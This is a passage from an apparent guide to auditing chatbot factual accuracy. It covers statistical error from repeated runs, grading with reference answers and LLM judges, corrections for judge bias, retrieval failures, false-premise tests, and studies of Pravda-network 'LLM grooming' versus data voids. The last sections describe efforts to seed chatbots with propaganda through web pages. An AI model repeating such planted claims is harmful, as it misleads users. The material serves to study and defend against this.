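With 112 prompts, new questions reduce the error far more than repeats do. Even an unlimited number of repeats could not bring the error for 28 questions below 6.5 points, because *B*/*n* doesn't depend on *k*. The two chatbots from the beginning of this section are the extreme cases. The one that always gives the same answers has a *W* of zero, so repeats don't reduce the error. The other is right 70% of the time on every question, so its *B* is zero and a repeat reduces the error as much as a new question does.

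An audit the size of *Stochastic lies* therefore gives only a rough idea of a chatbot's accuracy on other questions of the same kind. With the variances in the example, Bard's 73% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The researchers found that the three chatbots differed in accuracy (*p* = 0.002), but their test treated all 336 answers as independent, even though they concern only 28 questions. Miller warns against pooling repeats like this. The evidence that the chatbots' ranking would hold for other questions is weaker than the *p*-value suggests, unless all three had trouble with nearly the same questions.

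Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid the formula either. It reduces *W* but tends to raise *B*, because questions the chatbot sometimes got right become questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on a programming test and found that the lower temperature moved variance from *W* to *B* while the total stayed about the same.

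### How reliable is a single answer?

Repeats are necessary if the auditor wants to know what happens to an individual user. Take a question that the chatbot answers correctly with probability *p*. Two runs are both right with probability *p*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², so

test-retest agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement is 50% at *p* = 0.5 and 82% at *p* = 0.9, so even when the chatbot is usually right, nearly one pair of users in five gets one right and one wrong answer. Agreement is also 82% at *p* = 0.1, where the chatbot is usually wrong.

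The formula can be rewritten as 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), so an auditor can get *W* from the average agreement:

*W* = (1 − average agreement)/2

Two runs of each question are enough for an estimate. If 18 questions out of 100 are right in one run and wrong in the other, agreement is 82% and *W* is 0.09. In Wang and colleagues' factual test, Gemini 3 Flash Thinking's 80.7% agreement gives a *W* of almost 0.10, while Claude Haiku's 94%, at the other end of the range, gives 0.03. The variance between questions, *B*, is the total variance minus *W*. For Gemini, with 61.5% accuracy, the total is 0.615 × 0.385, or about 0.24, so *B* is 0.14.

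An auditor can't tell from an average agreement of 82% which answers to distrust. The chatbot may have a 90% chance of being right on every question, or it may be right every time on 64% of them and half the time on the other 36%. Distinguishing these cases requires repeating individual questions many times. At 95% confidence, four right answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, and ten in a row with a failure rate of up to 26%. It takes 29 right answers in a row to show that the chatbot fails on a question less than 10% of the time.

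Few audits can run every question 29 times. Auditors could ask each question four times and use the remaining prompts on those with mixed results, but a chatbot that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has about a two-thirds chance of making no errors in the first four runs. For the few questions where a mistake would do real harm, such as those about voter registration deadlines, planning 30 runs from the start makes more sense.

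### Measuring a change on the same questions

The calculation is different when auditors repeat a fixed set of questions later to see whether the chatbot has changed. A set that happens to be hard is equally hard in both rounds, so the variance between questions drops out of the comparison. If nothing has changed, only the variance within questions can make the two scores differ. Each round contributes *W*/(*nk*), and the variances of two independent rounds add up:

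standard error of the change = √(2*W*/(*nk*))

With a *W* of 0.09 and 28 questions asked once in each round, the standard error of the change in score is √(0.18/28), or 8.0 points. To rule out chance with the usual 95% confidence, the auditor would need to see a change of about 16 points, which in practice means a net gain or loss of at least five correct answers. With 28 new questions in the second round, the standard error would be 12.2 points, because the second set might be easier than the first.

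Repeats help much more here than they do in measuring average accuracy. Asking the 28 questions four times in each round halves the standard error to 4.0 points, just as asking 112 questions once would. Sida Wang similarly found that when two models are compared on the same questions, the variation between runs usually matters more than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, averaging over repeated runs cut the smallest detectable difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

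The formula is for testing whether the chatbot's answers to these particular questions have changed. Testing whether it has improved on such questions in general requires another term, because an update may help with some questions and hurt with others. If *D* is the variance of the change in *p<sub>i</sub>* between questions, the standard error is √(*D*/*n* + 2*W*/(*nk*)). A standard deviation of 20 points in that change, for example, makes *D* 0.04. With 28 questions and four runs per round, the standard error is then 5.5 points instead of 4.0, and more repeats can't reduce the part that comes from *D*.

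All of this assumes that the runs within a round are independent, which they may not be if an A/B test keeps an account on one version of the chatbot. Outsiders can't easily check this. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of repeated requests to three web interfaces in July 2026, could not determine whether the variation it measured came from retrieval, the model, routing or experiments by the companies. Spreading each round's runs over several accounts makes it less likely that they will all come from one unusual version.

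The order of the questions can also create a false difference between rounds. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked five chatbot configurations for the same political judgements twice a day for 30 days. Answers differed more between days than within a day, most likely because the order of the items changed daily but stayed the same within each day. An auditor who puts several questions in one conversation should therefore use the same orders in both rounds.

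Answers can change while the accuracy score barely moves, so an auditor who saves only the scores can miss most of the changes. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) gave a question-answering system a collection of web pages to search, then made the collection seven times larger while keeping the model, prompt and settings the same. Ning used the search auditors' method of counting how often answers differed between the two collections and subtracting how often they differed between repeated runs on the same collection. On 400 questions, the larger collection changed the meaning of the answer in an extra 10.25% of comparisons, while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Some wrong answers had become right, some right ones had become wrong, and others may have gone from one wrong answer to another.

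## How is a generated answer graded as true or false?

Search auditors can often grade the website a page comes from instead of the page's text. Once a website has a score, software can apply it to every result from that site. NewsGuard, for example, rates the reliability of whole news sites. For their audit of partisan bias in Google results, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues scored each site by how often Democrats and Republicans shared links to it on Twitter. Other auditors grade a page's stance, meaning whether it supports or rejects a claim, as NPR did when it looked for links that repeated propaganda uncritically.

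We can't use a source's score to determine whether a chatbot's answer is true. The chatbot may cite no source at all, or it may misreport a good one, as Meta AI did when it attributed a false story to *Le Point*. It may also take the correct voting age from a site that is wrong about most other things.

### Expert reference answers

The most direct method is to have experts write reference answers and people compare each response with them. *In Generative AI We Trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2023) did this in English, Russian and Ukrainian. The researchers used fact-checks and scientific sources to label 25 statements on five topics, including COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, as true, false or borderline. They presented each statement once without a source and once with each of four sources, such as "US officials", for a total of 375 prompts across the three languages. They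 entered the prompts by hand in ChatGPT and Bing Chat and asked for a verdict on each statement.

Five researchers then graded the 750 answers using a codebook, a set of written grading rules. For each answer, they recorded whether the chatbot had clearly answered the question and whether the answer was accurate. Their agreement averaged 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

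Grading mainly requires time from people who know both the language and the subject. The European Broadcasting Union used journalists. Grading the 6,000 answers in a modest three-language audit would take 200 hours at two minutes per answer, or 400 hours if two people grade every answer.

Agreement between graders is harder to interpret when a chatbot is nearly always right. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

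κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark two of 100 answers as wrong, with no overlap. They agree on 96% of the answers, which is about what chance would produce, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about zero. If they had overlapped on one answer, kappa would be 0.49. *TriQua* (2026), a paper on splitting texts into facts, warns that kappa can be misleadingly low when almost all the grades are the same. Auditors should therefore also report the raw agreement and how many answers both graders marked as wrong.

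The reference answer can also be wrong, even when graders agree perfectly. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) cites audits of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, that found about 30% of the original biology and chemistry questions contradicted published research. Reference answers about everyday facts are easier to get right, but any question that every chatbot seems to get wrong is still worth checking.

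### What a reference answer leaves out

A reference answer usually covers one fact, while a chatbot may write several paragraphs. Kuznetsova and colleagues graded only the chatbot's verdict on each statement, and they note that its reasons could also contain errors. Under this method, an answer that correctly rejects a rumour about vaccines would pass even if it cited an invented clinical trial.

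Reference answers that list required words can penalise an answer that contains no error. Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025), in *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, asked Meta's Llama 3.1 models 54 school questions. For "What is photosynthesis?", the required words included "sunlight", "carbon dioxide" and "glucose". The larger model's answers contained 97% of the required words in English and 87% in Farsi. The Farsi answers were less complete but no less accurate. Human raters scored incorrect information from 1 (none) to 3 (clearly incorrect), and the averages were 1.09 for English and 1.06 for Farsi.

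Some statements are neither simply true nor simply false. One borderline statement in Kuznetsova and colleagues' study was that even people with a second vaccine dose die from COVID-19. Some do, but the statement suggests that the vaccine doesn't work. A chatbot that calls it "true, but misleading" has given a good answer, but a grader with only two options would have to mark that answer either right or wrong.

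Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, asked five language models to label 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages as either true or false. Fact-checkers had used many different ratings, which the researchers sorted into five levels and then reduced to two, counting "mostly true" as true and "partly false or misleading" as false. GPT-3.5 made more errors on misleading claims than on plainly false ones, but some of these apparent errors may come from forcing half-true claims into one of two categories.

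Disputed facts need a different kind of reference answer. A range of accepted figures, like the one *Stochastic lies* used for Russian military deaths, allows for uncertainty, but it can reward the worse answer. A chatbot that states one number inside the range as settled fact would pass. Another might give both a high official claim and a low count of confirmed deaths, name the source of each, and fail because both numbers are outside the range. The reference answer could instead require the chatbot to give the source and date of an estimate and mention that other estimates differ.

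The published version of the three-language audit, *In generative AI we trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024), uses the more cautious phrase "in accordance with the baseline" for answers that the preprint called correct.

### Checking one claim at a time

To catch errors elsewhere in an answer, an auditor can split it into single claims and check each one. For example, an answer that gives Austria's voting age and the year of the law that set it contains two claims.

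A language model usually splits the answer into claims, and does it well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. Only one misstated the original answer, though another 13 were unclear without their context, for example because "he" no longer referred to anyone. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 text segments were split badly, but most of the problems were minor.

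Deciding whether each claim is true is harder and more expensive. Each claim may need its own web search and language model call, and *EAVer* (2026) points out that systems that check claims independently often repeat the same searches. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting an answer into claims improves the final verdict only if there is evidence for each claim and the checker grades the claims reliably. Otherwise, splitting may make no difference or even make the verdict worse.

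People who grade whole sentences miss errors too. *Averaging Bias* (2026) took summary sentences that human graders had accepted as faithful to the original text and had five language models check the claims in them. All five models found at least one unsupported claim in 13.9% of the sentences in one collection and 9.8% in another. The researchers then inspected ten of these sentences from each collection and confirmed errors in four from the first and five from the second. If those small samples are typical, about one in 20 accepted sentences contained an error.

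The auditor also has to turn the claim grades into a score for the answer. The share of correct claims is a poor choice if one claim matters most, since an answer with nine correct details and the wrong voting age would score 90%. Requiring every claim to be correct is very strict, since only 74% of ten-claim answers would pass if each claim independently had a 97% chance of being right. *VetScore* weights claims by the harm an error could do, which makes sense for medical advice, but people must also rate the harm. For most audits, it is simpler to report the accuracy of the main claim and, separately, the share of answers with any error.

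### Multiple choice

Multiple choice avoids most of this work because a program can easily read the chosen letter. A Stanford study of chatbots and news also included a multiple-choice check. But the letter is only part of the answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small open models in six languages. For one of its three question sets, a translated multiple-choice test of academic knowledge called MMMLU, the models had to pick an option and briefly justify it.

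Human reviewers agreed with the program on 98.1% of a sample of answers when they looked only at the chosen option. Agreement fell to 85.6% when they also considered the justification, mainly because the models had often picked the right option for a wrong reason.

The translated questions also had errors. Reviewers found major defects in 38 of 144 question versions, including fractions that had turned into dates. A program that grades by comparing letters can't distinguish such a defect from a mistake by the model.

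Multiple-choice options also make a question easier. If a chatbot can answer 60% of the questions without them and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores 60% + 40%/4 = 70% on average. Real users seldom supply four possible answers, so a multiple-choice score may overstate how often they get a correct answer.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. It typically receives the question, the answer, the reference answer and a set of grading rules, and it returns a verdict or a score. Yeom and colleagues used one to grade about a million answers. The grading took roughly 1,250 hours on single graphics cards, or a little over four seconds per answer, which is faster than a person could do it.

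They then compared a sample of the judge's grades with those of human reviewers who couldn't see the judge's grades. The two matched on 80.3% of the answers, but the judge's errors depended on the type of question. It marked 66.0% of the sampled multiple-choice answers correct, while the reviewers marked only 37.9% correct. On free-text questions, it marked fewer answers correct than they did. For one set of questions about history, geography and culture, the accuracy calculated from the judge's grades matched the reviewers' figure when the models had to answer in English, but was 11 points too low for Chinese and 14 points too low for Hindi. With about 50 answers per language, each of these figures is uncertain by about ten points either way.

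Such errors can change what an audit finds. When a program compared the letters on the multiple-choice test, the models scored 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. Under the judge's grades, the gap was only 3.8 points. (Some of the larger gap came from the defective translations.)

Automatic graders can be more lenient in languages they know less well. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight graders the same answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions tended to get higher scores than English, French or Italian ones. With a single pass mark that half of all answers reached, pass rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. Two newer graders showed the same pattern, with differences of 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B. All these graders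 scored general quality and safety without a reference answer, so the figures may not apply to factual grading. But together with Yeom and colleagues' results, they mean that an auditor can't guess which language a grader will favour.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges only correct answers, so every rejection was an error. On a reading test in 11 languages, GPT-4o accepted 92% of the answers and Llama 3.3 accepted 79%. Fu and Liu emphasise how inconsistent the verdicts were between languages, with kappas from 0.07 to 0.37 on this test. However, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of only 0.14 although it accepted nearly 98% of the answers, so the low kappas partly reflect how seldom some judges rejected anything. The acceptance rates are more useful to an auditor because they show how often a judge rejects correct answers.

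Few researchers check their judges this carefully. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that researchers commonly relied on a single judge and tended to trust it too much. Using several judges helps only if they don't share a bias, and Zhou and colleagues' graders largely favoured the same languages.

### Two scores when a chatbot doesn't answer

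Auditors can count non-responses (refusals, evasions and irrelevant replies) in the total or leave them out, which gives two accuracy scores:

- correct out of all questions = right / (right + wrong + non-responses)
- correct out of questions answered = right / (right + wrong)

The first score equals the second multiplied by the share of questions answered. If the chatbot answers everything, they are the same.

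Kuznetsova and colleagues' audit shows how far apart they can be. Besides a verdict on each statement, the researchers asked whether it was a conspiracy theory. Bing Chat often ignored this question in Ukrainian and Russian:

| Language | Right | Wrong | Non-response | Correct out of all | Correct out of answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 26% | 7% | 67% | 26% | 79% |
| Russian | 36% | 3% | 61% | 36% | 92% |

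Bing Chat was right on 76% of all prompts in English, almost three times the Ukrainian figure. In Ukrainian it mostly gave no answer, but when it did answer, it was usually right. The score across all prompts could therefore be misread as an inability to recognise conspiracy theories in Ukrainian. Scoring only the prompts it answered would hide how often users got no answer.

Counting non-responses can also reverse a ranking. In Saju and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was right on 73.3% of the claims it judged and GPT-3.5 on 69.4%. But GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims, compared with 16.6% for GPT-3.5, so it was right on about 42% of all claims and GPT-3.5 on about 58%. However, GPT-4o gave fewer wrong verdicts, 15% of all claims against 25%. Which model is preferable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, so an audit should publish the shares of right answers, wrong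 answers and non-responses. Skipping the hardest questions also inflates a chatbot's score on those it answers, and the skipped questions may differ between languages.

### How a judge creates a false gap

Suppose a chatbot is equally accurate in two languages, but the judge is not. Let *A* be the true accuracy, *r* the share of right answers the judge accepts and *w* the share of wrong answers it catches. The measured accuracy *M* consists of the right answers that the judge accepts and the wrong answers that it fails to catch:

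*M* = *A* × *r* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *w*)

Let the true accuracy be 80% in both languages, and let the judge catch 90% of wrong answers in both. It accepts 95% of right answers in the first language and 85% in the second. Measured accuracy is then

- first language: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78%
- second language: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 70%

The audit reports an eight-point gap where none exists. Asking more questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

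A judge with the same error rates in both languages can't create a gap, but it shrinks a real one by multiplying it by *r* + *w* − 1. With the first language's error rates, this factor is 0.85, so a true gap of ten points would be measured as 8.5.

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation for *A* gives the true accuracy:

*A* = (*M* + *w* − 1) / (*r* + *w* − 1)

For the second language, the formula gives (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.60/0.75 = 80%. It comes from medical statistics, where it corrects for imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

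To estimate *r* and *w*, people have to grade a random sample of the audit's answers in each language without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each sample must contain both right and wrong answers. If the auditor used the first language's error rates for both languages, the corrected figure for the second would be 0.60/0.85 = 70.6%, and the false gap would grow from eight points to more than nine.

The same applies to comparisons between chatbots. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. For one judge, the factor *r* + *w* − 1 was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. Applying the same correction to both models can then lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which is more accurate.

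The correction also adds uncertainty, because *r* and *w* are estimates. If the judge grades *n* answers, and the human sample contains *m<sub>R</sub>* right and *m<sub>W</sub>* wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

√[*M*(1 − *M*)/*n* + *A*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m<sub>R</sub>* + (1 − *A*)²*w*(1 − *w*)/*m<sub>W</sub>*] / (*r* + *w* − 1)

Suppose that in each language the judge grades 1,000 answers to different questions, and that people and the judge both grade another 200, of which 160 are right and 40 wrong. The standard error of the corrected accuracy is then 2.5 points in the first language and 3.8 in the second, and the standard error of the gap between them is 4.5. If the auditor ignored the judge and used only the 200 human grades per language, the standard error of the gap would be 4.0 points, so in this example the judge's 2,000 extra grades make the estimate slightly worse.

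Fiedler also tested a method called PPI++ that makes better use of the human grades. It starts from the accuracy they show and adjusts it according to how the judge's score for the large set differs from its score for the human-graded sample:

*A* = human accuracy in the sample + λ × (*M* in the large set − *M* in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones, and is near zero for a useless judge. In this example, the best λ reduces the standard error of the gap to 2.9 points. Getting the same precision from human grades alone would require about 370 graded answers per language instead of 200.

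## When an answer is wrong, did the search or the model fail?

Most of the big chatbots can now search the web before they write, so part of the search-engine audit method works on them. The pages a chatbot cites existed before anyone asked the question, and an auditor can collect and compare them like search results. When an answer is wrong, these pages can also help show whether the search missed a page with the right answer or the model had one and wrote something else.

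Let *f* be the chance that the chatbot finds a page with the right answer. Let *a<sub>1</sub>* be its chance of answering correctly when it has found one, and *a<sub>0</sub>* its chance when it hasn't, whether from memory or by luck. Its accuracy is then

*A* = *f* × *a<sub>1</sub>* + (1 − *f*) × *a<sub>0</sub>*

Suppose *a<sub>1</sub>* is 97% and *a<sub>0</sub>* is 30%. If the chatbot finds the right source 90% of the time in one language and 75% of the time in another, its accuracy is 90.3% in the first and 80.3% in the second. A ten-point gap between two languages can therefore come entirely from the search, even if the model reads both equally well.

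Out of 1,000 questions, the first case gives:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Found a page with the right answer | 873 | 27 |
| Found no such page | 30 | 70 |

Search failures account for 70 of the 97 wrong answers, even though the search succeeds nine times out of ten. A perfect search would raise accuracy to 97%, while a model that never misread a page would raise it only to 93%.

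To fill in such a table, an auditor has to open the cited pages and check whether any of them contains the reference answer. This gives only an estimate of *f*, because a chatbot may read pages that it doesn't cite. Search failures and model failures can also overlap, since the model usually writes the search query and chooses which results to use. Sometimes neither is at fault, because no reliable page on the subject exists.

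### Same-day news in six languages

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well chatbots find and report facts only hours old. From 9 to 22 February 2026, the Stanford-led team collected the top 15 articles each day from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles aren't translated from English. Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's articles into 25 five-option questions a day in the same language. Most asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation, and the wrong options were often near misses. Six models answered all 2,100 questions, for a total of 12,600 answers.

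The paper gives conflicting descriptions of what the researchers tested. Its introduction refers to web interfaces, and Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, calls the chatbots "user-facing". But the paper's limitations section says the queries went through APIs from US servers, and an appendix reproduces API responses. The study therefore used APIs, with each company's web search turned on. The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could, which ordinary users can't do. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, accuracy on factual questions was about four points lower through the interface than through the API, but that was without web search, so the difference here could be larger or smaller.

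The best models did very well:

| Model | All six services | US & Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Every model did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services.

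All these scores are for multiple-choice questions. On 6 April, the researchers gave the models a new day's questions both with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70 to 71% without them, depending on which of three LLM judges graded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points, Grok 4 about 13, and GPT-4o mini 22. The models' ranking stayed the same. No human graders checked the judges, but the three judges agreed on 94.7% of the answers, so grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

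#### What caused the errors

Three LLM judges then sorted the 1,497 wrong multiple-choice answers by cause and attributed 71.5% to retrieval errors. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the model had not found enough relevant material, and in another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details. The model misread the right page in only 3.3%. A further 9.2% were formatting errors, as when GPT-5 explained why option D was correct but submitted option A.

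These counts suggest that the 97% in the worked example is realistic. The models gave 11,103 right answers and made 426 errors unrelated to retrieval. If they had found the right source in all of these cases, they would have answered correctly 96% of the time when they had it. The true figure is probably a little lower, because some of the right answers must have been guesses.

The sorting of errors by cause is less certain. All three judges agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors. For 141 errors, each judge chose a different cause, so a fixed order of priority determined the category. Even if all 141 had wrongly ended up in the retrieval categories, retrieval would still account for 62% of the errors. But as Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge, the judges couldn't tell whether the search engine was poor or the model had written a poor query.

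Some answers marked wrong may be right. One question in Hindi asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but a model found an English-language shipping site that gave 10 to 12%, and answered 10%. The grading shows only that the model's answer didn't match the BBC's figure. The BBC had also reported that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from each season's figures, chose "five million", and was marked wrong.

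#### What happens without a search

To measure how much search contributes, the researchers turned it off. Accuracy on the US & Canada questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. That is still well above the 20% expected from guessing, even though the models finished training before the events took place. A model that knows the background to a story can often rule out some of the options.

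The same test helps explain the gap in Hindi. Without search, GPT-5 scored about 60% in Hindi and 58% in English, so the Hindi questions were no harder to guess. Turning search on added 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi.

We can use the formula to estimate how often GPT-5 found the right source. If *a<sub>1</sub>* is 97% and *a<sub>0</sub>* is GPT-5's score without search, it found the source for about 79% of the English questions and 41% of the Hindi ones. But *a<sub>0</sub>* may be lower than that, because a misleading page can lead the model to abandon a good guess. If *a<sub>0</sub>* is only 30%, the estimates become 87% and 68%. Either way, GPT-5 found the right source less often for Hindi questions, but the size of the difference depends on *a<sub>0</sub>*, which the study didn't measure.

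Suzgun and colleagues think the models often switch to English pages when asked in Hindi. English Wikipedia was the most-cited website for Hindi questions, ahead of any Hindi news outlet. But it received only 3.1% of the citations, and a ranking of single websites doesn't show what share of all cited pages were in English. The American servers may have made English results more likely. BBC Hindi also carries more local, transport and education news than the other services, and the models did worse on these topics in every language. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers compared questions on the same topic.

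The BBC is easy to find on the web, so the scores would probably be lower for smaller news outlets. It also bars some AI companies from collecting its pages, which puts companies that comply at a disadvantage. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers. Claude never did, but it got 90.4% of the questions right by using other sources. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, and its lead over Grok 4 was only 0.6 points.

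### Questions that contain a mistake

None of these questions contained deliberate mistakes. For a separate four-day test, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to create versions of the US & Canada questions with one fact altered in each. One article said that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative programme. The altered question attributed the figure to the Heritage Foundation. The models could choose 53%, another percentage, or "Insufficient information to answer".

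Four models answered 100 altered questions each. On ordinary questions from the same service, they had scored between 88% and 96%.

| Model | Pointed out the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

A different model comes first in each of the two columns, partly because of how the test defines a right answer. In one place, the paper says that a model could succeed by rejecting the premise or finding the true facts. Elsewhere, it counts only declining to answer as success. Under the second definition, a model that wrote "the figure is 53%, but it comes from a different organisation" and chose 53% would fail, even though that is the most useful reply. The share of false premises that a model pointed out is therefore a better guide to how useful it would be, and GPT-5 did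 badly on that measure too.

The chatbots in NPR's propaganda test did much better, but they could look for published rebuttals. Nobody had published corrections of the mistakes in the altered questions, so a model had to compare the question with the original report to notice a mistake. The researchers suspect that models instead accept the user's version of events and look for pages that fit it. A false premise could then lead the search to the wrong page or make the model misread the right one, and the test doesn't separate these two effects.

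Suzgun and colleagues describe this as a test of the models' limits, not of their everyday performance. It covered only English, and real users may make mistakes that are easier to spot than those in the test.

### Why do chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites?

A search can also work as intended and still return propaganda. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, NewsGuard analysts Sadeghi and Blachez (March 2025) described a network of websites called Pravda, Russian for "truth". They reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic others call "LLM grooming". As evidence of intent, they quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. The American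 Sunlight Project, which also studies disinformation, had given a similar warning a month earlier, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers, according to Heise's *Poisoning training data*. The test doesn't show that the chatbots got these stories from Pravda sites. The network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so a chatbot could have found the same story at its source.

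False pages can affect a chatbot through its training data or through its live searches. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers left Pravda sites out of its training data, but a chatbot using such a model could still find those sites in a search. When an audit is run with search on, its results can't show whether a false claim came from training or from search. Asking the same questions with search off, as Suzgun and colleagues did with news, would show whether the model had learned the claim in training.

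#### The case for data voids

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different explanation: data voids. These are topics with little reliable information, so a search turns up whatever else exists. On 22 April 2025, the researchers entered 13 English prompts into the web interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers.

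Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Four of the 34 answers used the Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, but a third of those 30 treated the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports.

The citations depended heavily on the type of prompt:

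| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Five about obscure claims on Pravda sites | 160 | 20 |
| Three about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all types of prompt. The citations appeared only for narrow claims that reliable media had mostly ignored, so the researchers attribute them to a lack of better sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged a claim as disinformation.

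The pattern is good evidence against a broad effect on the models themselves, but much weaker evidence against deliberate seeding through search, because planted pages would also be most visible where they had no competition. A data void explains why a chatbot picks up a false page, but not why someone published it. The researchers accept that a campaign could target such gaps but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. An article in Lawfare argues that some falsehoods end up in search results incidentally, while others are planted for chatbots to find.

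The test also included only three prompts about widely debunked claims, so the zero in the table is weak evidence about other well-known falsehoods.

#### Counting citations instead of errors

Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, looked for Russian state sources of any kind, not just Pravda. He tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five topics about the war in Ukraine for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. On each topic, he asked a neutral question, a biased one and a malicious one that demanded material to support a fixed opinion. He asked every question in five languages.

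About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source owned by or tied to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. Only two links in the collection led to the Pravda network. This fits Alyukov and colleagues' finding that people rarely come across Pravda unless they ask about something obscure, although the two studies used different questions.

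These figures are not error rates, because an answer can cite the Russian foreign ministry to explain what Russia claims, and a malicious question is likely to elicit such sources. The institute also says that outsiders don't have enough data to tell whether LLM grooming is happening on a large scale.

Counting links by website can miss propaganda too. ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site for an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and a list of banned websites would not have caught it. The Decoder reports that when Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's sites in March 2025, it began using the network's posts on the Russian social network VK instead. An auditor who counted only links to Pravda's own sites would have recorded an improvement.

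Newer studies have found much higher rates, but on questions chosen to be difficult. In Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on contested topics. The researchers had picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage, known as data voids. The result shows how badly a model can do on such topics, but the study had no well-covered topics for comparison, so we can't tell how much the lack of coverage contributed.

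The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned Russian organisation. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims and 52% rebutted them. Another 31% used the organisation's narratives without attribution.

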